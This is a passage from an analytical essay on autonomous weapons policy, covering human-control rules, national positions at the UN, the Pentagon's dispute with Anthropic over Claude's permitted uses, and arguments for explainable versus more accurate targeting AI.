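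In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should expand the directive's definition beyond the munition itself to include the software that selects targets and directs other weapons. As that software takes over decisions from operators, a definition tied to the drone would leave out the system making those decisions.

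Congress may turn part of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, requiring human supervision but not human approval. The bill was apparently still before Congress in early December.

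The Pentagon may not always follow its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts. These principles come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the survey weakens the claim that existing rules suffice, because rules that depend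 on internal review need staff to carry it out.

### No time to approve a shot

Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres per second comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If six missiles come together, an officer who had to approve each interception would have five seconds per missile, even if detection and aiming took no time. A gun with a range of only two kilometres would have just over two seconds to fire. Requiring approval for each of those shots would prevent the ship from defending itself.

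The argument from missile speed is correct, and few supporters of a fixed rule dispute it. They would exempt defensive systems aimed at objects. A missile carries no crew and can't surrender, its course shows that it is attacking, and the ship's crew can watch the defensive system and switch it off. Directive 3000.09 treats these systems separately for much the same reasons. The speed of missiles is therefore a reason for an exception, which states can write into the rule.

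The exemption must be carefully defined, because an aircraft is also an object but has people in it. It must also exclude weapons that are defensive in name only, such as a drone that "defends" a base by searching the villages around it. The argument doesn't easily extend to attack. A rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, but that is enough time for someone to look at a picture. In the revised American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reporters saw, AI is expected to shorten the time from "sensor to shooter", according to NDTV. But shortening it is a choice, and a commander attacking a parked launcher can accept some delay that the crew of a ship under fire can't.

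### When jamming cuts the link

Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most depend on a continuous link to an operator, and a single small attack drone may need a team of three to six people. Jamming, hills or distance can break the link, and most drones then drift off course or crash.

Last-stage guidance is one way for a drone to complete an attack after losing its radio link. A pilot watching live video flies the drone towards, for example, a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood. Near the launcher, jammers drown out the radio signal or trees block it. The pilot therefore marks the launcher on the screen while the picture is still clear. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it without the link. The pilot cannot approve the strike at the last moment because they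 can no longer see the video or send commands.

This attack would break a rule that a person must be able to cancel until the moment of impact, but not a rule that a person must approve each attack beforehand, because the pilot approved this one by marking the launcher. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, along with "fire and forget" missiles. In the last seconds, the software may still switch from the launcher to a car passing in front of it, or the crew may climb out with their hands up. Guided missiles have long carried the same risks, and here a person was looking at the place moments earlier.

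The harder case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has seen a target. An army might send one to look for launchers 40 kilometres behind the front, where jamming is constant. Once the link fails, the drone can turn back, or it can search and attack by itself. A fixed human-in-the-loop rule forbids the second option, and the surviving launchers will keep firing.

It is unclear how far anyone has got with such drones. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has truly fielded full autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same analysis they are less careful, and urge the United States to hurry, saying that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

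Part of the reply is that both armies fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. The other part is to let a weapon search for launchers by itself in an area without civilians, within the ICRC's limits. That gives up the fixed rule, but it seems the better policy for this case, provided the area really has no civilians. The argument does not extend to drones that search for people, because people may surrender after the link is lost.

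### Rivals who may not hold back

According to NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability. Support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command would bring together many kinds of unmanned systems,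 most of which need not select targets by themselves.

If two drone swarms meet over a front line and only one side's drones wait ten seconds for a person to approve each shot, that side will probably lose its swarm, and perhaps the soldiers under it. A state that adopts a human-in-the-loop rule alone accepts this disadvantage with no assurance that other states will follow.

A treaty is the usual way out of such a bind, because each side gives up only what the others give up, but it is hard to see how anyone would check compliance with an approval rule. Inspectors can at least look for physical evidence of blinding lasers and landmines. Two drones, however, can be identical except for a software setting that lets one of them attack without asking, and an army could change that setting the night before a battle.

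Even so, the argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters suggest. Waiting ten seconds is a serious disadvantage when machines fight machines. It matters much less when the target is a man on foot who can't outrun the drone, as long as the link holds. An enemy's conduct also doesn't affect whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a farmer, and an army that fields an unreliable weapon first may mostly kill its own people with it. Bondar and Mande call indefinite caution "not a neutral posture", but they recommend that the United States gain experience in training and exercises and systematically evaluate where the systems fail. A state could do all of that and still strictly limit what it uses in combat.

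### How much control governments accept

Russia took the most permissive position of the states that spoke at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law but said states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans and argued the weapons could reduce harm. Russia is hard to hold to its promise of human control because it alone would decide what counts as control.

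Turkey told the UN group that references to control in the group's text should not be taken to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understands the text to allow a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within limits that a person authorised beforehand. The first point is compatible with the ICRC's position. Turkey differs from the ICRC more sharply in opposing any binding treaty.

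The United States objects to the word "control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations said this was too weak to protect civilians, according to Varella. The American phrase describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander could act in good faith and with care but still have no means of influencing the weapon after launch.

China's position is less clear. At the September meeting it supported further development of rules within the Convention but did not say how much control it wanted. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features included having no human involvement at any stage and being impossible to switch off once started. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all those features, so a ban limited to such weapons would barely restrict China.

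India and Israel have resisted a treaty. India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, arguing that binding rules were premature. Israel abstained and has held that existing law is sufficient. Austria, by contrast, told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control and warned against a multitude of national interpretations. Even Austria's position does not require a person to approve every shot.

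### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the disagreement, previously a diplomatic one, also arose over a contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

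Varella reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and troops did not yet exist. He objected to the technology of the day, which is different from believing that a machine should never decide to kill. His objection also concerned general-purpose models like Claude, so it has little bearing on a ship's gun or on software that steers a drone towards a launcher its pilot has marked.

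The Pentagon applied the argument from existing law to contracts. It held that if the law permits a use, the military and not a supplier should decide whether to go ahead. Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The military nevertheless kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

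Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have split. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Anthropic could enforce its contract through the way it trained Claude. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system built on the model might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

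The Pentagon and Anthropic worried about different errors. The court's example was a system that fails to fire when needed, while Amodei was concerned about one that fires when it shouldn't. Both worries are reasonable when users can't fully predict how the software will behave. Failure to fire is the more pressing concern in missile defence, where it could lead to the loss of a ship, and mistaken firing is more pressing for weapons that look for targets among civilians.

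The designation still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

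Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was preparing to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work by the following month. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is a broader list than the two uses at the centre of the dispute. The June memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

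Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement against Anthropic. The reported wording barred OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, so that clause may have excluded very little. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published a plainer limit, saying its contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. As written, this is close to the restriction Anthropic had refused to drop.

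## The case for requiring targeting systems to be explainable

Anyone who sets limits on a weapon or approves its strikes has to know something about how it works. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) wrote that people widely expect military AI to behave predictably and for reasons they can understand. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, published when the study appeared, stated that nobody had made clear what role understanding plays in complying with existing law, or how to measure whether there was enough of it.

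Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that official interest has since cooled. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, but its revised strategy set no goals for achieving it, and a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI doesn't mention it. Meanwhile, the arguments for explainability have become more precise about when an explanation would help and who would benefit from it.

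### Before use

Suppose the makers of the imaginary launcher classifier photographed every launcher on gravel and every civilian lorry on tarmac. The network may learn to recognise gravel instead of launchers. It would do very well on test photographs from the same places, but it would mark lorries in a quarry for attack. If engineers could see which parts of each picture led to the output "launcher", they would notice the gravel and take new photographs before any army bought the software.

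*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) compares requiring explanations to setting an exam in which students have to explain their answers. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can be enough when a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives the example of a soldier who decides that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The soldier is right, but only by luck, since the charity helps combatants too. A superior who knew only that the soldier had been right so far could not anticipate the soldier's next mistake.

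Better testing could also expose the gravel problem. A single trial on tarmac might be enough, but testers would have to think of running it, and they can't list every situation a weapon might meet. Explanations help them choose what to test. Testing is still necessary, because a model that responds to all the right parts of a launcher may still miss half the launchers that are under snow.

Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. They can reject a weapon as indiscriminate if users can't direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The ICRC argues that opacity could make a weapon indiscriminate, but that seems doubtful for a fixed network with a well-measured error rate. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because it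 was too imprecise to hit specific targets in Zagreb. The tribunal was concerned with where the rockets would land, and an opaque weapon could pass that kind of test.

Explanations probably help reviewers more in setting conditions on a system's use. A reviewer who learns that a classifier depends on the outline of the launch tube can approve it for open roads and forbid its use where camouflage nets hide the tube. Commanders then receive a short list of situations to avoid. Kwik and Van Engers point to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators didn't know about them. The operators had ten seconds to veto an engagement, and their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, according to UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*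 (2022). That was too little time to study an explanation, but the army could have studied the system's weaknesses before the war.

### At the moment of decision

When an autonomous weapon searches without supervision, nobody reads an explanation before it strikes. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, concludes that explanations have "zero value during deployments" of such weapons. The crew can't study the weapon's choices in advance either. In an example Wood takes from Holland Michel, a drone is sent to map a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is reliable, its users don't know what it will find, so they can't know what it will do. A list of explanations for everything a weapon might encounter would be too long to use, and a shorter list would leave out important cases.

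Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests a partial solution, which is to program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. It would hold fire if, for instance, the explanation pointed to gravel. Software would still be doing the checking, and the check works only if the explanation describes what really caused the output.

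Where a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, Salmanowitz expects explanations to help them notice mistakes early. UNIDIR is more cautious. It considers displays of what a system is doing now more valuable during operations than explanations of what it has already done. A ship's crew with only seconds to act needs to see that the gun has turned towards an airliner, and can find out why later.

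Decision-support systems are different because a person reads their output before anyone attacks. Suppose software recommends bombing a house and gives an 87% probability that it is an enemy command post. UNIDIR uses the same figure to show that an operator learns little from such a number, and can't know whether 87% is enough or what the other 13% means.

Now suppose the software also shows its evidence: the phones of four enemy officers are in the house every Thursday, and an informant has seen a radio mast on the roof. An analyst might know that a dentist on the ground floor treats officers on Thursdays, which isn't in the software's data. She might also recognise the informant's report as one she already has on file. Without seeing the software's evidence, she would have counted that report twice, once from her own file and once as part of the 87%, and been more certain than she should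 have been.

Kwik and Van Engers seem to disagree. They see little point in trying to interpret a system at the moment of deployment because, they argue, few commanders have the technical knowledge and nobody can analyse an algorithm properly when lives are at stake. But they are writing mainly about physical weapons and set decision-support software aside. A commander about to launch a munition needs to know how it will behave over this terrain and against this enemy, while an analyst looking at a list of houses needs to know why a particular house is on it. For a planned strike, the analyst may have hours to find out.

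Explanations also carry risks. UNIDIR warns that they can overwhelm people with detail, or persuade them to accept a result they should have checked further. Wood fears that explainability will become a "check box", and that armies will hand explainable systems to people who barely know them. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system could have been explained, and Wood blames poor cooperation between the crew, the system and other units. So explanations don't replace training. The analyst could use the software's reasons only because she already knew about the dentist and the informant, and only experiments can show how often real reviewers could do the same.

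### After a strike

Suppose a strike has destroyed a civilian bus. If the classifier mistook a roof rack for a launch tube, the army would collect new training data. If an officer used the classifier in snow against his instructions, the army would hold a disciplinary hearing. If an old intelligence file listed the bus as a troop carrier, the army would correct the file. To choose the right response, the army has to know which of these happened.

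Good records are enough to reveal the forbidden use and the outdated file. Only the roof rack error requires investigators to know why the classifier produced its output. Explainability therefore adds less to an investigation than its supporters sometimes suggest, but in that case it is needed urgently, because every copy of the classifier has the same fault and other units may be using it that night. Kwik and Van Engers note that states have a legal duty to prevent violations from recurring, which here means correcting or withdrawing every copy. They also note that a munition may destroy itself when it hits its target. If it was out of contact at the time, its data may be gone too.

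Boothby thinks human error differs from machine error mainly because others can identify and understand a person's mistake, forgive it, and learn from it. He is a little generous to people, who often give sincere but wrong accounts of why they acted. Still, investigators can question a soldier and compare his account with those of others. If the mistake was made by an opaque network, they may never find the cause, or may find it too late.

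Explanations matter to criminal courts as well, because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Kwik and Van Engers discuss the American case against Coscia, a trader whose algorithm placed false orders to manipulate prices. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that did this, and found that he intended it. If he had only told a learning algorithm to maximise profit, and it had found this tactic by itself, a conviction would have been much less likely. Similarly, a commander can escape blame for a weapon he knows nothing about, but he accepts the risk if he launches it knowing that a certain kind of enemy camouflage causes it to attack civilians.

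By the same reasoning, UNIDIR worries that if a system were fully explainable, the operator might take all the blame for an error because the reasons were on the screen. That could be as unfair as blaming nobody. Salmanowitz would look for responsibility above the operator, with whoever decided to delegate the task to the system after seeing how it behaved in tests. Courts would also need a record of how long the operator had to read the explanation.

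### Who needs which explanation

So far, "explanation" has meant several things, depending on who wants one.

| Reader | What they need to know |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Which features of the data drive the outputs, across thousands of cases |
| Legal reviewer | Under what conditions the system fails, and whether instructions can keep it out of them |
| Commander | What the target profile includes and excludes, and how terrain, weather and enemy deception affect it |
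| Operator | What evidence supports this target, how old it is and where it came from |
| Investigator | What caused this output, and which data, settings and people contributed |
| Victim or family | Why the attack happened, who is answerable and what will follow |

One document could not serve developers, operators and commanders. An operator with two minutes would have no use for the developer's charts, and the operator's short summary would leave out the patterns that developers look for. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, accepts that a commander doesn't have to be a programmer, but a commander does have to know how the weapon will act in a particular place.

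The readers also depend on one another, since commanders learn about a system's weaknesses from reviewers, who learn about them from developers. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, finds that many of the people who must turn the law's abstract principles into technical specifications lack legal expertise. A developer who doesn't know that a lorry can become a military objective through its use won't think to tell the reviewer how the classifier handles lorries.

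Victims are the hardest people to give explanations to. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that civilian rules already require explanations for people harmed by automated data processing, and argues for a similar legal requirement for weapons. But armies keep their targeting methods secret, and Sullivan thinks they are right to. An account of exactly what a classifier looks for would also show the enemy how to disguise a launcher. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* makes the more modest request that states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. An army could go a little further without much danger. For example, it could tell a family that the software had connected their house to the wrong phone number, but not reveal how much weight the software gives to phone numbers.

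### The precautions argument

Sullivan bases the main legal case for explainability on the duty to verify targets. He argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to recommend it and how the system weighed that information. If she can't say why the system selected the target, she can't show that she took the precautions the law requires.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object it is. A commander given only a score of 87% knows which house the software has selected, but she can't assess the reliability of information she hasn't seen or say what use of the house makes it a military objective.

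A rocket launcher beside a road is a much easier case, because she can look at the picture, and a launcher is a military objective by nature, whatever features the software used to find it. The precautions argument is therefore weak for launchers and warships but strong for houses, lorries and people, whose status depends on how they are used or what they are doing. Sullivan likewise sees the most promise for AI in telling military from civilian targets, but more difficulty with civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. An American naval handbook requires an "honest determination" in those cases, based on all the relevant facts available.

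Even when the target is a house, the law doesn't say how a commander must verify it. She could send a drone to watch it or find independent intelligence. Kwik and Van Engers agree that no rule expressly prohibits opaque AI, although they argue that a fully opaque system could make some legal duties impossible to fulfil. A commander can lawfully open an inquiry based on an unexplained recommendation, but an attack based on it alone would be hard to defend.

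Radar and informants are weak examples for critics of explainability who argue that commanders already rely on things they can't explain. Few officers could say how a radar separates an aircraft from rain, but the engineers who built it can, and they can tell the officers when it fails. Informants support the critics' argument even less, because intelligence officers ask an informant how he knows, what he saw and what he wants in return. An analyst can't ask those questions of a targeting system that gives only a score, such as 87%.

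Wood offers a better comparison, likening opaque AI to a combat assault dog. Nobody can know the dog's exact reasons for what it does, but its handler has trained with it for so long that he can tell when it will behave and when it might not. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and thinks a detailed description of them would do little to help a stranger. An animal psychologist may understand a dog's motives better than its handler does and still predict its behaviour worse.

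Wood is right that familiarity and a long record can justify relying on something without an explanation, but targeting software differs from a dog in relevant ways. An update can change a classifier overnight, and people may not be able to develop a handler's feel for a system that can mistake a turtle for a rifle. A flawed classifier may also be running on a thousand drones, whereas a dog's bad habit is limited to that dog.

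A targeting system's record of accuracy is most useful when the next case resembles the earlier ones, and an explanation can help users judge whether it does. An officer who knows that the classifier responds to the shape of the launch tube has some reason to trust it on an unfamiliar road, and much more than if she knew only that it scored 96% in the desert.

Boothby also argues in commanders' defence that they are entitled to assume any system their state issues to them is lawful, provided they stay within the limits its reviewers set. This sensibly moves much of the burden of understanding the software from the officer in the field to the ministry that bought it. But a review completed years earlier cannot have verified that a particular house was a military objective, so a commander who bombs it must still explain why, even if the state's approval may excuse her from explaining how the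 software works.

Kwik and Van Engers accept that making systems explainable may take money and time and somewhat reduce their performance. They acknowledge that giving up performance looks odd if a better-performing system would save more lives, and they don't say how much performance a state should be willing to lose.

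## The case for putting accuracy before explainability

Suppose an army has to choose between two systems that find rocket launchers. One is opaque, and 2 of every 100 targets it recommends are civilian vehicles. Officers can see why the other recommends a target, but 4 of every 100 targets it recommends are civilian vehicles. If the army acted on 1,000 recommendations, it would hit 20 civilian vehicles with the opaque system and 40 with the explainable one. If each vehicle carried three people and all of them died, 60 more people would die with the explainable system.

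This is the outcome argument for putting accuracy first. One of the main reasons for wanting explanations is to protect people from mistaken attacks, and an officer's ability to explain the error doesn't help the people in the extra 20 vehicles attacked by mistake. It therefore seems perverse to insist on explanations if more people then die in such attacks.

### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic is simple, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions:

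- A real choice: the more accurate system has to be the opaque one. If a readable model does just as well, the army has nothing to trade.
- Figures that hold: 2 and 4 must be the error rates in this war and against this enemy, not only on a test range.
- Equal review: if officers stop none of the opaque system's errors, they need to stop more than half of the explainable system's errors to reverse the result. If they stop a fifth of the opaque system's errors, they need to stop more than three-fifths of the other's.
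- Equal use: an army with a faster system may attack more often. If it strikes three times as often with the opaque system, it will hit 6 civilian vehicles in the time it would have hit 4 with the explainable one.
- Equal harm: two strikes on full buses can kill more people than four on parked lorries.
- Equal misses: a launcher that the system fails to find may go on to fire at a town.
- No learning: engineers who can see why a system fails may fix it sooner. Suppose the army makes 100 strikes a month, and the explainable system's errors fall from 4 in the first month to 3, then 2, then 1, while the opaque system stays at 2. After six months each will have made 12 errors, and from then on the explainable system will be ahead.

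These assumptions can be wrong in either direction. If explanations persuade officers to approve targets they should have checked, as UNIDIR fears, the explainable system's record will be even worse.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) mainly challenges the assumption about review, arguing that we can learn little from a system's accuracy about the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time by themselves and 53.9% of the time with advice from software that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help because they usually stuck to their own answer when the software disagreed. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people rely on software when they should, though he admits that most current methods of explanation have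 made little difference. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results once human use is taken into account, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it. Comparing results this way is the right test, provided that the army counts the wrongful strikes made by people and software together.

The outcome argument also assumes that the number of wrongful deaths settles the moral question. Sparrow objects that the case for using robots whenever they do better than people relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist framework, which judges acts by their results. This is a weak objection to choosing the opaque system over the explainable one. If the army is certain to use one of them, the one that kills fewer civilians is the better choice on almost any moral view. The objection is stronger against anyone who concludes that using either system is acceptable.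 Not every defence of autonomous weapons needs that framework. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends some of these weapons using just war theory, without adding up gains and losses across different people.

### Robots and frightened soldiers

The outcome argument originally compared machines with people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin wrote that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot lacks fear and anger, and it can hold fire because it has no need to protect itself. It can combine information from more sensors than a person could in the same time, and it need not make new information fit existing beliefs, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done. It might also report crimes by the soldiers beside it, an idea Arkin repeated ten years later in *The question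 of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020).

His evidence about people comes largely from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which included hitting or kicking them and damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

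The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but weak evidence of how often they mistake civilians for combatants. Removing anger would help prevent revenge killings, but it would not help a robot tell a farmer from a fighter. Some of the advantages come from removing people from danger rather than from autonomy. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away can also hold fire without personal risk, although Arkin worries that killing from such a distance makes people numb to it.

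Arkin's policy is much more cautious than his prediction. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers could show that the weapons protect civilians better than soldiers do. He would then allow them only on narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would use them in intense wars between states but not against insurgents, who live among civilians. He also wanted people to be able to override them. Sparrow, who supports a ban, agrees that confining the weapons to narrow settings may make it far easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

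Arkin supports judging weapons by the civilians they spare, but he did not argue for opaque machines. His laboratory hoped to turn the laws of war into explicit rules that a robot could reason with, and to make clear who was responsible for the robot's actions. His work therefore offers little support for fielding a neural network because of its test score.

### The lesson from medicine

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 for putting accuracy before explanation in medicine. He pointed out that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the disease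 from returning, until trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the extra errors.

He thought a system needed more than a good test score. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to the task its makers had shown it could do accurately. He also wanted researchers to compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals to keep checking it after they adopt it.

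One of his examples shows why the task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It was right, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger. A targeting model trained on past strikes could go wrong in the same way. It might predict very accurately which houses analysts will approve for attack, which is different from predicting which houses are command posts.

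London concludes that people should match the data to the decision, and that they can do this without an explanation. But someone had to notice the odd result for asthma before anyone could ask what the data meant, and such results are easier to notice in a model that people can read. The researchers who reported the asthma problem preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and correct.

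London's argument is much less persuasive in war than in medicine because accuracy is harder to test. Medical researchers can give a new treatment to a random half of their patients and compare the results, but an army can hardly assign villages at random to different targeting systems, so it has to rely on test ranges, simulations and recorded footage. According to an analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), the US Department of Defense did not even appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of its AI systematically, much less predict it.

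Unlike a patient's mole, enemy soldiers also adapt to detection. Once they suspect how they are being found, they will cover, paint and move their launchers. Mistakes are also harder to discover in war. If software wrongly labels a mole as cancer, a biopsy will reveal the mistake, but after a strike behind enemy lines, the army may never learn who was in the vehicle and may count some of its errors as successes.

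Unlike patients, who accept the risks of a treatment for the sake of their own health, civilian lorry drivers have not consented to the risk of being attacked. That is a good reason to be reluctant to attack at all, but it does not favour the explainable system. If all the drivers on the road could vote beforehand, without knowing whose lorries the army would hit, they would presumably choose the system that makes 2 mistakes over the explainable one that makes 4.

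The lack of trials and follow-up weakens the analogy more, because without them the army can't be confident that the numbers really are 2 and 4. Explanations wouldn't supply the true numbers either, but a warning that the classifier relies on gravel is more useful to an army with little evidence than a similar warning would be to a hospital with years of good trial data.

London also accepted that people can reasonably expect explanations in fields such as structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well. His argument was about fields where they don't. Targeting involves both kinds of judgement. Most people could not explain how they recognise a launcher in a blurred photograph, so good results may be all that anyone can ask for in that task. But an attacker who targets a house has to know what makes it a military objective.

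Even doctors and medical ethicists have not settled the matter. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build them. A very accurate system is no help if the doctors or military officers it is meant for ignore it. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. If that distinction carries over to war, London's argument supports opaque decision-support software more than opaque autonomous weapons.

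### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also rejects a general rule that AI must be explainable, but his reasoning leads to a very different result for weapons. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it can do, not on who or what makes it. A father will want to know why his daughter hit her brother, but he doesn't need to know why she suddenly started dancing. Robbins includes weapons targeting among the usual examples of decisions that need a justification.

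He then argues that people who can judge a system's explanations don't need machine learning. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan and gives its reasons. The explanation is useful only if someone at the bank can tell acceptable reasons, such as high debts, from unacceptable ones, such as the applicant's height. But if the bank already knows which reasons are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. For strikes, this is stricter than what many supporters of explainability want, since they would accept a neural network with good enough explanations.

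People can judge a network's reasons even when they can't write rules to replace it. People know that a launch tube is a good reason to call a vehicle a launcher, but nobody can write simple rules that will find a launch tube under netting in every kind of light. A network can learn to find the tube, and a person can still judge whether the tube is a good reason. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as the presence of gravel, without a complete list of good ones.

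Robbins's positive proposal, to use opaque systems for tasks that need no explanation, is more useful. His examples include flagging moles for a biopsy and listening to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Software for the second task recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds faster on average. An army could use an opaque classifier in much the same way, to decide where to send a surveillance drone. An officer would then need her own reasons for a strike. Buijsman similarly concludes that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system.

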